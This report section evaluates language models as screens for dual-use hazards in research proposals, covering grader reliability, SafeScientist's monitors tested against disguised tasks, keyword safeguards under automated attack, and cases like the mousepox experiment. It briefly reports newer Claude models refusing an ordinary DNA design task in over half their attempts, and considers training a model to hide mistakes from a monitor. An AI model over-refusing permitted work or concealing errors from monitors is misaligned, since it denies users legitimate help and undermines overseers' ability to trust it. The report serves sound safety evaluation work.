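Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. The two reviewers disagree on 8 proposals in 100, so Dₒ is 0.08. They gave 200 verdicts between them, 10 of which were flags. Two verdicts drawn at random from the 200 would differ about 9.5% of the time, so Dₑ is about 0.095. That makes alpha about 0.16. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.80, and *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, a study of suicide-risk assessment, classes anything below 0.60 as poor.

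Alpha also works for scores, where it can treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* points out that the reviewers don't all have to rate every item, which is useful if a model reads every proposal and people read only some.

Correcting for chance can make a big difference. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, three experts answered multiple-choice questions about 24 papers on microbes and cancer. At least two of them agreed on 310 of 336 answers (92%), but alpha was 0.34. The researchers decided that alpha was too sensitive to single answers with so few raters, and designed their own measures. They may be right about the sensitivity, but agreement between two of three experts is a fairly lenient standard.

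A test also has to produce some variation in the ratings for alpha to be meaningful. If every proposal is hazardous and both reviewers flag all of them, the expected disagreement is zero and alpha can't be calculated. *From API to Action*, which compares four companies' language models on data from clinical trials, reports the same problem with a related statistic, Cohen's kappa. On one question, all the models' answers were the same, so agreement was 100% and kappa was undefined.

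Even a very high alpha doesn't show that a screen is right. *iRULER* (2026) had a language model score each essay in a set five times with the same rubric. Alpha across the five runs was at least 0.82 for every criterion and 0.95 for the total score. The model's agreement with human experts, measured with a version of kappa, was only 0.52 to 0.66 on the individual criteria and 0.68 on the total. Alpha and kappa are different measures, so their values are only roughly comparable.

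A hazard screen could have the same fault. If a model always scores research on toxins high and research on persuasion low, five runs will give nearly identical scores and all miss the same dangerous persuasion study, so a majority vote among them won't help.

Average scores can hide disagreement too. For *LabCompiler* (2026), eight biologists checked a sample of the scores that a model judge had given to work on laboratory protocols. The experts' average scores were within 1.8 percentage points of the model's. This is encouraging, but the individual scores may still differ, just as the two imaginary reviewers disagreed although both flagged 5% of the proposals. Researchers at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, propose a statistical model that estimates how scores vary with the grader and with features of the text, such as its length. With enough data, it could show whether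 a model grader is consistently more lenient than people or favours long answers.

### RAND's tests of automated grading in biology

In the RAND study *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (2025), Persaud, Lee and colleagues had 11 language models explain how to carry out common laboratory techniques, and used an automated grader to score the explanations against a rubric. They report that the grader performed on par with human experts in preliminary investigations, but that firm conclusions would require a more rigorous study.

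A follow-up study, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), measured grading error on 48 of these biology answers. Three biologists with doctorates graded each answer using a rubric that listed up to 22 points it should contain, and the researchers treated the average of their grades as correct. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, given the whole rubric in one prompt, was off by an average of 12.0% of the scale, compared with 18.7% for three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology. But after the researchers controlled for differences between individual graders, the model's advantage shrank to 1.5 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. The test was also too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 8 percentage points.

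It seems fair to conclude that GPT-4.1 graded about as well as educated non-experts, and it did so for 16 cents, against $240 for each person. It did not match the experts exactly. An error of 12% on a scale from 1 to 5 is about half a point, which could easily move a borderline proposal across a threshold. Results also varied a lot between models. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model from Anthropic, was off by 26.3% with the same rubric. (Both models are now well behind the best available, so newer ones might do better.)

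Dev and colleagues also found that more elaborate instructions often made grading worse. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests and models' responses to them, which people have graded for how far each model complied. When the researchers broke the HarmBench rubric into weighted sub-criteria, GPT-4.1's error rose from 9.8% to 23.5%. Splitting the definition of DURC into separate questions could cause a similar problem, but this result may not be decisive, because the researchers set the weights using synthetic examples and suspect that the method fitted those examples too closely. On the biology answers, where each point on the list was fairly clear-cut, checking one point at a time cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error to 15.5%, though it didn't help GPT-4.1.

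The synthetic examples caused more trouble when the researchers used them to tune the prompt automatically. One model wrote the examples to match a target score, another graded them, and an expert corrected any wrong grades. After tuning, GPT-4.1's error on HarmBench was 46.9%, nearly five times its error with the plain rubric. Dev and colleagues think the examples probably didn't represent the real responses. Tuning a hazard screen on invented proposals carries the same risk, and testing it on more invented proposals would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

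Grading the biology answers in these studies was easier than screening proposals for hazards, because experts had listed in advance what a good answer should contain and the grader checked for those items. A hazard screen can't rely on such a list, because nobody can write one for a proposal that doesn't exist yet.

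## What does a second model catch?

Screening models work best when a proposal states its hazard openly, for example by naming a dangerous agent or a dangerous result the researchers hope to achieve. Most of the evidence comes from requests that test writers chose for being hazardous, so it is better evidence about recall than about false alarms.

### SafeScientist and its benchmark

*SafeScientist* introduces a benchmark, SciSafetyBench, to test its AI research system, which includes an ethical reviewer. The benchmark contains 240 risky research tasks, 40 in each of six fields: physics, chemistry, biology, materials science, information science and medicine. Each field has ten tasks of each of four types: those where the user openly wants something harmful, those where the user hides a harmful aim behind an innocent-sounding request, those that could cause harm the user doesn't intend, and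 those that are legitimate but dangerous to carry out, such as testing an alloy that gives off toxic dust. In another 120 tasks, an AI agent must operate one of 30 simulated instruments, such as a centrifuge or a high-pressure reactor, within its safety limits.

A task can count as openly malicious even if it is politely worded and never mentions hurting anybody. In one published example, someone who claims to be doing research politely asks for bacteria that resist several antibiotics. The hazard is visible because the request includes the intended outcome, and a real proposal might well include it too.

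All 240 tasks are risky, but it isn't clear that every one should be rejected. For example, a laboratory that tests alloys needs a protocol for handling the dust, and refusing to write one wouldn't make anyone safer.

### The prompt monitor

Of the system's four monitors, the prompt monitor is the closest to a proposal screen, since it checks the user's request before any work begins. It combines two models. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, assesses the meaning of the request. SafeChecker looks for known tricks for getting around safeguards and sorts requests into pass, warning and reject. A warning means the research is risky but still worth exploring. The system rejects a request if either model does.

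The developers ran the monitor on the tasks as written and on seven disguised versions of them. They also tested each model alone, along with GPT-4o, the general OpenAI model that runs the rest of the system.

| Monitor | Tasks rejected as written | Average over all eight versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 30.1% |
| Llama Guard | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| SafeChecker | 84.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama Guard and SafeChecker together | 86.7% | 78.7% |

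If the test used all 240 tasks, as the percentages suggest, the combined monitor caught 208 undisguised tasks and missed 32. Adding Llama Guard made little difference here, since it caught only about 6 of the roughly 38 tasks that SafeChecker missed.

The developers don't break these results down by type of risk. All 32 misses could be among the 60 tasks of one type, such as unintended harm, in which case the monitor would have missed more than half of that type's hazards. A recall of 86.7% is good evidence that the monitor recognises many hazards, but not that it covers every type.

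### What the 35% improvement measures

The best-known claim about the system is that it improves safety by about 35% over earlier AI research systems. The peer-reviewed version of *SafeScientist*, from November 2025, repeats this claim in its abstract. The figure is a difference between average scores, not the share of hazards caught.

GPT-4o gave each system's papers a safety score from 0.5 (extremely high risk) to 5 (almost no conceivable misuse). The test covered 20 biology tasks, in which the systems reviewed the literature and wrote papers but ran no experiments. Two earlier systems, AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory, both averaged 2.45. SafeScientist without its prompt monitor averaged 3.30, which is 34.7% higher. On this scale, 2.5 means significant risk with weak safeguards and 3 to 3.5 means moderate risk with some concrete safeguards, so SafeScientist's average paper was safer but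 still carried moderate risk.

With SafeChecker switched on, the average rose to 4.83. However, the system rejected 18 of the 20 tasks, and each rejected task automatically received a 5. The other two papers must have averaged about 3.3, the same as without SafeChecker, so the whole gain came from refusing tasks. The quality scores for this version also rest on those two papers, because the developers excluded rejected tasks.

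The judging also has problems. GPT-4o judged the papers' safety and was also the default model for writing them, and the developers gave the judge instructions similar to the ethical reviewer's. The judge also gives credit for specific safeguards, so a paper could score higher just by describing more precautions.

The developers compared GPT-4o's scores with human ratings and found a correlation of 0.80. This is encouraging, but the check was small. Three people with higher education rated ten ideas each, so the check didn't measure how well people agreed with one another. The ideas also came from six score bands, and a wide spread makes a high correlation easier to get.

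### What the other three monitors contribute

The collaboration monitor is an agent that joins other agents' discussion as they develop a research idea. When it took part in the group discussion, the average safety score across the six fields rose only from 2.67 to 2.73. When it intervened later, while another agent was summing up the idea, the average was 4.0. However, the caption of the preprint's table describes each value as "a placeholder". That wording may be left over from drafting, but I would want the numbers confirmed before using them to decide where to put a screen.

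The tool-use monitor checks how an agent operates the simulated instruments. It raised the share of safe operations from 43.3% to 50.0% when the user meant well, and from 5.8% to 47.5% when an instructor tried to mislead the agent. Fixed rules decided whether the settings were safe, so this test is more objective than GPT-4o's scores. Its results are also less favorable, since about half of the operations were still unsafe with the monitor running.

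The ethical reviewer reads the draft paper at the end and compares it with the ethical standards of leading AI conferences. Across 120 tasks, papers revised in response to its review scored 44.4% higher for ethics than the drafts. A review at this stage can improve what the system publishes, but it comes too late to prevent an experiment.

Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SciTrace*, tested a similar set-up using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model. The average safety score was 3.42 with no ethical review, 4.12 with SafeScientist's reviewer, and 4.89 with their own reviewer, which also receives the warnings from earlier stages. But their complete system also scored 4.89, so the reviewer probably doesn't account for all of the second increase.

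Their main addition is a checker that looks at an agent's whole sequence of actions. They found 80 tasks in which SafeScientist's monitor had approved every action but GPT-4o judged the whole sequence unsafe. The checker caught 63 of these (79%). In one biology task, an agent made three database and prediction requests that each looked harmless, and the checker stopped the third and redirected the agent to a harmless organism. A proposal screen could do the same by reading all the steps of a plan together.

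Swaminathan and colleagues report that SafeScientist rejected between 85% and 90% of tasks on four different models. It is safer to treat their study as an extension of SafeScientist than as independent confirmation, because some of the scores they list for older systems are identical to those in the original paper, even though they name a different underlying model.

### The Biosecurity Agent

Meng and Zhang's keyword safeguard is part of a larger system called the Biosecurity Agent. They tested its three word lists on 60 prompts and also used them to filter CORD-19, a large collection of coronavirus papers.

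| Word list | Recall | False positive rate | Share of CORD-19 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.5% |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.07 | 20.9% |
| Long | 0.73 | 0.43 | 70.4% |

Even the long list missed about a quarter of the harmful prompts, and a laboratory that used it to screen coronavirus research would block most of that research. The SafeScientist monitor had a higher recall, 86.7%, but it was tested on different material and its developers reported no false positive rate, so we can't tell from these results which screen is better.

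Meng and Zhang got much better results when they also trained the language model behind the screen. They trained Llama 3, a small model from Meta, on pairs of acceptable and unacceptable answers so that it would prefer the acceptable ones. On a larger set of adversarial prompts, the share that got a harmful answer past all the safeguards fell from 59.7% to 3.0%. In repeated tests with an automated attacker, average recall rose from 0.67 to 0.91, while the false positive rate fell from 0.27 to 0.03. It's unusual for both to improve at once. However, the model was learning to refuse harmful questions, which is simpler than working out what a research plan might lead to.

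### Do models know enough to judge?

A screening model needs knowledge of virology to recognise hazards in virology proposals. The best-known test of this knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published in 2025. It covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but excludes explicitly hazardous material. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes several non-public successors, including the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test.

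Models now do better than experts on some of these tests. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model called Beam scored 52% on the virology test, compared with about 21% for human experts, and tied for third among 13 models. On the human pathogen test, all 13 models scored between 48% and 61%, compared with 31% for experts. The questions are hard and the scoring accepts only exact matches, so the low human scores don't mean that experts know little about their subject.

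Even a model that wasn't built for biology can roughly match experts on a biology test. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that Code World Model, which Meta built for programming, scored close to the expert biologists' 33% on the molecular biology test.

Results on practical tasks are similar. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three tasks that combine molecular biology with programming. Biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience spent 175 hours on the same tasks. Every agent beat the median expert on every task. However, the agents were weakest where there was no published method to follow, which may be the case for proposals for new research.

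So lack of knowledge is probably not the main obstacle, at least in the parts of biology these tests cover. But a model that scores 52% still gets nearly half the questions wrong. And because the top five models on the human pathogen test scored within one percentage point of each other, a laboratory choosing between them would need to compare them on something other than knowledge.

### Knowing about a hazard and noticing it

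An exam question identifies the issue to consider. A question about why an experiment failed, for example, already establishes that something went wrong, so the model only has to find the cause. A proposal for a new experiment may be 20 pages long, with nothing to indicate that the problem is on page 14. A model that could answer every question about page 14 correctly could still miss the problem when screening the whole proposal.

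GPT-4o rejected far more SciSafetyBench tasks when asked to judge them than when asked to carry them out. In tests by Swaminathan and colleagues, GPT-4o with no added safeguards rejected none of the tasks. *SafeScientist* used GPT-4o as a monitor, and in that role it rejected 65% of them. The set-ups differed in other ways too, but the gap is large, and it's a good argument for a separate screening step. The model could apparently recognize many of these tasks as objectionable, even though it didn't reject them when asked to carry them out.

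Asking a model to judge the risk helped much less when the hazard was hidden. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, the dangerous part of each Red-Team task is in an attached file, such as a protein sequence, that the agent has to analyse to find the hazard. GPT-5.5 and Grok, a model from xAI, refused 13% of these tasks when asked to do the work, and correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% when asked to assess the risk. The result is preliminary because the providers' filters blocked many runs.

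Some models object without being asked. Liu and colleagues disguised the harmful purpose of one of their three tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models had also beaten the median expert but rarely refused anything, so capability doesn't guarantee caution. The refusals don't prove careful judgement either, since both newer Claude models also refused a much more ordinary DNA design task in more than half of their attempts.

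Training a second model may help more than giving it better instructions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, describes a 2024 benchmark in which models judged the safety of recorded agent activity. The models had much room to improve, and training them specifically to judge safety helped, while changing the prompt did not.

### Harms that the author hasn't named

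A more demanding job for a screening model is to list harms that the proposal doesn't mention. The way SciSafetyBench was built offers some indirect evidence that models can do this. *SafeScientist* gave models from OpenAI and Google definitions of the four types of risk and asked them to find plausible high-risk tasks in the scientific literature. Human experts then checked that each task was factually correct and risky. The models must have produced a fair number of sound suggestions, since 240 tasks ended up in the benchmark. But *SafeScientist* doesn't report how many suggestions the experts rejected or corrected, so it's unclear how much of a reviewer's time such a list might waste.

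The models had also been asked to look for danger. In an ordinary review, most projects are harmless, and a model that always produces a list of harms will produce one for those too. In a published discussion from the SafeScientist project, agents are developing a new way to deliver drugs, and the monitor warns about dual use and asks for access controls. The warning is sensible, but it comes straight after a malicious agent has hinted that the system might have other, more discreet applications, so the example doesn't show whether the monitor would have raised the concern without that hint.

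A direct test would start with ordinary projects whose authors had named few or no harms. The model would list the harms it could foresee. Experts would write their own lists before seeing the model's, then rate each harm on the model's list for plausibility and severity. The ratings would show how many of the model's warnings were worth reading, but the experts' lists would be needed to find any important harm the model had left out.

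### Where the evidence is good

The evidence that a second model catches dangerous requests is strongest for biology and chemistry requests that name a dangerous agent or outcome in plain language. SafeScientist's prompt monitor caught most of its undisguised tasks, and Co-Scientist's test on 1,200 adversarial goals also supports this, although Google published no rejection rate. The evidence from physics and materials science is weaker, partly because the GPT-4o judge is less reliable there. In an informal check on 60 tasks, Swaminathan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's safety scores correlated with human labels at about 0.81 in biology and chemistry, but only about 0.62 in physics and materials science.

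Many of these numbers come from models that are now well behind the best available. GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3 produced the main SafeScientist results, Llama 3 was the model in the Biosecurity Agent, and SciTrace used GPT-4o and three other models of similar age. The choice of model can make a big difference. When the developers of *SafeScientist* ran their system on four other models, the average safety score ranged from 2.77 with Llama 3 to 3.89 with GPT-4.1. (GPT-4.1 also had the lowest score for scientific quality, so it may have achieved some of its safety by writing less useful papers.)

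Newer models would probably catch more of the openly stated hazards. ABC-Bench and *BioSecBench-Refusal* tested models from 2026, and their results give less reason to expect the same improvement on hazards that a model has to infer.

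## What does a second model miss?

A screening model can miss a hazard because the text doesn't contain the information it needs, or because it has the information and draws the wrong conclusion. Better models should make fewer errors of judgement, but they still won't have the information missing from the text. Researchers have measured how often models overlook hazards in laboratory scenarios and attached files, but for most other kinds of miss there are only individual cases and arguments.

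### Hazards outside the text

A screen that reads only an abstract learns what the project is for and what its author expects to find. The risk may lie elsewhere, for example in the choice of strain, in the code, or in a dataset that the team plans to publish. An abstract is short, and most authors use the space to explain why the work is worth doing. (Screening of bioRxiv preprints by title and abstract has run into this limit, as the next section explains.)

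Data can be hazardous even when it is collected for an ordinary reason. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* points out that research on toxicity, flammability and some drug properties has raised dual-use concerns, and that anyone with a computer and basic coding skills can now use machine learning in chemistry. Suppose a team proposes to measure the toxicity of several thousand household chemicals so that regulators can set better limits. Nothing in the plan is alarming, but the finished table might also help somebody train a model to look for poisons. To notice this risk, a reviewer would have to consider data that hasn't been collected yet.

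The closest measurement comes from BioSecBench-Refusal, where models had a low refusal rate on tasks with a hazard in an attached file, even though they could open the file. A screen that received only the covering text would presumably do worse, but how much worse is unknown. To measure the difference, a developer could give the same model each proposal twice, first as an abstract and then in full with its data and code, and count the hazards it found only the second time.

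When a proposal involves an AI research agent, the screening model may lack information about the agent itself. The instruction "Search the literature and run suitable experiments" has different consequences for an agent that can execute code and order reagents than for a chatbot. *Autonomous Research Agents* argues that evidence about a model's safety in conversation is not valid evidence about a research system built on that model, because the safety guarantees no longer hold once the model has tools and web access. A screening model should therefore receive a list of the agent's tools along with the proposal.

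An author can also leave out or disguise a hazard on purpose, and a screen that relies on the author's description offers little protection against that.

### Hazards spread over several proposals

Two proposals that are harmless separately can be hazardous together. In a hypothetical example, one team wants to build a model that identifies authors by their writing style, and plans to test it on dead novelists. Another wants to archive anonymous posts by political dissidents for historians. A reviewer could reasonably pass both, and the teams may never have heard of each other. But anyone with both the model and the archive could try to unmask the dissidents.

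In an August report on defending against biological weapons made with the help of AI, RAND (2026) makes a related point about hostile actors who spread their activity over several AI models and suppliers. According to the summary of the report's main conclusions in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, each organisation sees an ambiguous signal, and the pattern emerges only when somebody analyses the signals together. That requires a central system for sharing information, which no single organisation can provide.

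This argument is not based on measurements, and research proposals differ from the cases RAND had in mind. The two teams in the example mean no harm, so neither does anything suspicious. They may also have good reason to keep their plans from each other, since rival laboratories don't usually share unfunded ideas.

Comparing proposals with one another also takes a lot of computation. A set of 10,000 proposals contains about 50 million pairs and about 167 billion groups of three. If a model wrongly flagged only one harmless pair in 10,000, it would raise about 5,000 false alarms from the pairs alone. A developer would need to narrow the search first, perhaps by having a model summarise what each project would make possible and comparing only the summaries that seem to fit together. This narrowing would miss some dangerous combinations.

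The problem is easier within a single project, because one system has access to all the steps. The whole-sequence checker that Swaminathan and colleagues built caught most of the hazards that step-by-step monitoring had missed. Their system also keeps a running record of risk. When the agent moves from ideas to experiments, the reviewing model checks the tools the agent intends to use. If there were earlier warnings, it also receives those, with instructions to apply more scrutiny. When the agent writes up the work, the reviewing model looks for details that should be redacted before publication.

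Such a record is most useful when an early step looks slightly worrying. If every step looks harmless, there may be no warnings to pass on, and the system has to rely on the checker that reads the whole sequence.

Developers of a proposal screen may also be able to look for dangerous combinations in advance. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes a 2025 project in which Chen and Cong had an AI agent search for unsafe sequences of tool use. The agent ran each sequence to confirm that it was unsafe, wrote rules to prevent it, and tested whether the rules worked. Screen developers could borrow most of this method, but they couldn't run a dangerous biology experiment to confirm the risk.

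### Hazards that appear only in the results

The best-known example began as pest control research in Australia, where mouse populations surge about every four years and each plague costs grain growers about $75 million. Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw, two researchers in Canberra, wanted to make a virus that would spread among mice and leave them infertile. They worked with mousepox, which doesn't harm people.

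The Atlantic Monthly's *Designer Bugs* (2002) describes the experiments. An early version of the altered mousepox virus sterilised 70% of the females that received it in one strain of mice but failed in two other strains. The team altered the virus again to make it work in one of those two, a strain that normally survives mousepox. In January 1998 they gave the new version to ten mice, and all ten were dead by the end of the month. By November they knew that it also killed 60% of mice vaccinated against mousepox.

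The researchers had set out to make a contraceptive for mice. Mousepox is closely related to smallpox, so they realised at once that a similar change to smallpox might make it deadlier. The later result suggested that vaccination might not protect people from the altered virus.

It is unclear whether anyone could have foreseen this result from the proposal, which described a useful purpose, a virus that was harmless to people, and a secure laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0* reports that Australian government authorities reviewed and approved the experiment. *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification* (Godbold, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) reports that the researchers themselves called the result "totally unexpected".

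Two other virologists, Müllbacher and Lobigs, disagreed in *Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted* (2001). Godbold and colleagues also cite the argument that "available evidence fully predicted" a more virulent virus. But Müllbacher and Lobigs open their article by saying that changes in the virulence of modified viruses are generally hard to predict. Both claims can be true, since a specialist might know the relevant work unusually well in one case. Still, Müllbacher and Lobigs were writing after the result, when it was much easier to tell which earlier papers mattered.

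The Atlantic Monthly's account suggests that a reviewer could have partly foreseen the result. The team wanted the alteration to suppress part of the animals' immune response so that the virus would survive long enough to work, but it suppressed too much. A reviewer could therefore have asked, from the proposal alone and without imagining an unknown mechanism, what would happen if the intended effect turned out stronger than planned. Answering confidently would have required specialist literature, and finding the death rate among vaccinated mice probably required the experiment.

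The reviewer would then have needed to look beyond mice and ask what the result might mean for a different virus. Even then, the proposal might have passed, because the American definition of dual-use research of concern excludes dangers that experts consider highly unlikely. Godbold and colleagues note that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, has criticised the lack of a standard for judging what is "reasonably anticipated".

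Testing whether a current language model spots the problem in the original plan would prove very little, because the case is famous and the model's training data almost certainly covers it. A fair test would use proposals whose surprising results came out after the training data ended. It would also include similar proposals whose results were as expected, to measure false alarms.

Godbold and colleagues' second example is more disputed. In 2014 EcoHealth Alliance, an American research organisation, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund work on modified coronaviruses to assess their pandemic risk. The NIH later said the work fell outside its policy on enhanced pathogens because it did not expect the viruses to be more transmissible or virulent in humans. Some of them were more virulent in animals altered to resemble humans in relevant ways. DARPA, the US defence department's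 research agency, rejected a similar research proposal from EcoHealth Alliance. Godbold and colleagues count the NIH's judgement as a failure to anticipate the outcome. This example is weaker evidence than mousepox because a result in altered animals doesn't directly refute a forecast about people.

One unexpected result can make similar ones easier to foresee. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* reports that the Australian government favoured publishing the mousepox results largely because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. A screening model can use that warning too, but the warning will help most with proposals that resemble the mousepox work and much less with unexpected dangers of a different kind.

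AI research systems may make it harder to judge a request's risk from the request alone. In *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of simulated scientific misuse in 12 disciplines, harmfulness scores rose by more than 32% for agentic systems with deep research capabilities, which can carry out extended searches and combine what they find. The benchmark measures what systems produce, so it doesn't give a miss rate for proposal screening. But it suggests that a reviewer who judges a request by what an ordinary chatbot would answer will underestimate some of the risk.

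The scores come from an automated judge whose agreement with experts was 90% better than that of the strongest earlier method. That improvement is relative, so it could mean a rise from 0.2 to 0.38 or from 0.4 to 0.76. The size of the increase in harm is therefore somewhat uncertain.

### Tools that somebody could reuse

Some projects produce a tool that is harmless in its intended use but dangerous in another. The researchers who build it may not think of the other use.

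Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, uses AI to discover drugs. An arms-control conference in Switzerland invited it to speak about how people could misuse this technology. "The thought had never previously struck us", the company's researchers wrote (quoted in King's College London, *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*, 2022). To prepare, they changed their software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours it had generated 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons.

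*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that nobody made or tested the molecules, so their toxicity is a prediction. It says the company demonstrated how easily someone could redirect the tool, and that the hazard doesn't depend on whether each prediction was right.

A proposal for the original software would have described a program that finds medicines and gives lower scores to candidates likely to poison the patient. A reviewer would have found no dangerous product or bad intention in it, and a screening model might well have counted the toxicity prediction as a safety feature. The prediction was a safety feature, but it also made the misuse possible.

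The same thing can happen with models trained on biological data. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* notes that a model that can design therapeutic antibodies against influenza could also help someone adapt a virus to its host.

The company's researchers said that people in their field have no training in thinking about misuse and that machine-learning research doesn't require it. They recommended that applications to funders and review boards include a statement of broader impact, which a screening model could check. But a proposing model can write a plausible impact statement about anything in seconds, so the statement would be poor evidence that anybody had thought about the impact.

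A rubric could instead ask what would happen if somebody reversed the tool's goal. But the answer is at least slightly worrying for nearly every program that designs molecules, and for many other tools, so the reviewer would then have to judge how much the tool adds to what is already available and who will be able to use it. A flag might lead to controlled access rather than rejection. The researchers suggested this for their own field, where users would send requests to a model through an interface instead of downloading it.

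This evidence consists of a demonstration and the researchers' admission that they had overlooked the risk. It shows that experts can miss this kind of hazard, but not how often a screening model would miss it.

### Practical hazards in the laboratory

People learn much of laboratory safety by doing the work and seldom write it down. A proposal may specify a solvent and a temperature without mentioning that the container is open or that the person next to it is in a hurry, so the reviewer has to picture the work and notice what could go wrong.

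*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models do this. It has 765 multiple-choice questions on laboratory safety and 404 realistic scenarios from biology, chemistry and physics. The tasks for each scenario included listing the hazards and predicting the consequences of a particular unsafe action. The study evaluated 19 models, though not every model took every test.

| Test | Best model | Score |
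|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, text only | GPT-4o | 86.55% |
| Predicting the consequences of an unsafe action | DeepSeek-R1 | 85.85% |
| Listing the hazards in a scenario | GPT-4o-mini | 67.85% |

The first two tests point the model to the problem. In the third, the model has to find the problem itself, as it must when screening a proposal, and the best score is 18 percentage points lower than on the consequences test. This drop is probably the clearest measurement of the difference between knowing about a hazard and noticing it.

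Results also depended on the kind of hazard. Models averaged 70.31% on the most common hazards, 63.83% on harm to the laboratory environment and 56.35% on the most likely incidents. They scored lowest, at 52.91%, on improper operation, which is also what a written plan is least likely to include.

In one scenario, students heated flammable solvents in open containers. GPT-4o's answer included several differently worded warnings about fire but omitted burns from hot containers and the effects of breathing the vapour. Zhou and colleagues found more generally that models' answers tended to focus on the most dramatic danger and neglect others. Similarly, a dual-use screen of a proposal that mentions a frightening pathogen could produce four sentences about the pathogen and overlook the proposal's dataset.

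GPT-4o-mini, which is smaller than GPT-4o, apparently got the top score by listing more hazards, which gave it more chances to match the experts' list. When every model had to name exactly 3, 5 or 10 hazards, GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o-mini. Scores rose with the length of the list, but more from 3 to 5 hazards than from 5 to 10. A screening model could also raise its recall by listing every conceivable risk, but someone would have to read the longer list.

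These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well score higher. Zhou and colleagues warn against assuming this, because newer and larger models did not consistently beat older and smaller ones on the scenarios. Part of that inconsistency came from the length of the answers, so the inconsistency is a weak basis for predicting how models from late 2026 would do. The benchmark also concerns accidents in ordinary laboratories, such as those caused by an unsafe hot plate, so a model's score may not show how well it spots misuse risks.

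No reviewer of a proposal could be expected to find practical hazards that are visible only in the laboratory, such as a blocked exit or missing goggles. A camera could catch these, and *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) tests models that can interpret images, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, as laboratory monitors.

### Hazards outside the listed categories

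A rubric or list directs a model to the hazards its writers thought of. The 2012 and 2014 US policies on dual-use research of concern covered work with 15 pathogens and toxins. Godbold and colleagues reproduce the list, which includes smallpox but not mousepox. A screen that followed the list would have passed the Canberra mousepox experiment even if it had predicted the result exactly.

Pannu and colleagues prefer questions about capabilities to lists of pathogens. They cite a US National Academies expert panel that considered it futile to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states will misuse biology. But someone still has to choose which capabilities to ask about, and a rubric written by biologists may not cover persuasion or computer security.

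*Risks of AI scientists* uses a broader scheme that classifies risks by the user's intent, the scientific domain and what the harm would affect. Its domains include informational risks and emerging technologies. The "emerging technologies" category is a useful reminder that the list is incomplete, but a reviewer can't tell from it what to look for.

AI safety research is an awkward case because work meant to be protective can produce something harmful. Suppose a team wants to know whether its monitor can detect a model that hides its mistakes, so it proposes to train a model to hide them as well as possible and test the monitor on it. The experiment may be necessary, since a monitor is hard to trust if it has never been tested on a model that conceals well. But if the training succeeds, the team will have such a model and a training method that others could copy. The jailbreak collection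 described at the start of this report is a similar case.

A biology rubric would pass this proposal. A broader one might also pass it if the word "safety" in the stated purpose lowered its risk score. This weakness is plausible but has not been measured. A developer could test for it by writing pairs of proposals with the same experiment but different stated aims, and checking whether the scores differ. To test how well the model detects hazards its rubric doesn't name, the developer could remove one category from the rubric and count how many hazards of that type the model still flags.

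### What would fix each kind of miss

A better model, more context and a later review fix different misses, and the evidence for each kind of miss varies in strength.

| Hazard | Evidence that screens miss it | Most promising remedy |
|---|---|---|
| In methods, data or code outside the text | Measured for attached files | More context, and a model able to interpret it |
| Spread over several proposals | Measured within one project, argued across projects | More context |
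| Visible only in the results | Individual cases | A later review |
| In the reuse of a tool | One demonstration | A better model or a better rubric |
| In laboratory practice | Measured on scenarios | A better model, with details of the laboratory |
| Outside the listed categories | Argued | A better model and a broader rubric |

A better screening model should help when the proposal already contains the clues. Training may help too. When Zhou and colleagues trained a small Llama model on parts of their benchmark, its scores on the matching tests rose by 5 to 10%, and it listed hazards nearly as well as the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Training it to list hazards also made it better at predicting consequences. It is unknown whether large models would benefit in the same way. An improved screening model would help less if it shared the proposing model's blind spots, which a later section considers.

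More context means the full proposal, the data, the agent's tools and any related projects, rather than general background. When Zhou and colleagues gave models extra safety material retrieved from a reference collection, most of the models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, did worse. The researchers suspect that accurate but general information distracted the models from subtle clues in the scenario. A screening model may therefore gain more from a short description of the actual laboratory than from lengthy safety guidance.

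Catalogues of biological functions could be an exception, because they can be specific to the plan. Godbold and colleagues have labelled thousands of sequences that help microbes cause disease, based on what each sequence does to the host. They argue that such labels would help scientists and regulators recognise dual-use research of concern before it happens. A screening model that looked up a proposal's sequences in such a catalogue would depend less on its memory, but nobody has yet shown that this reduces misses.

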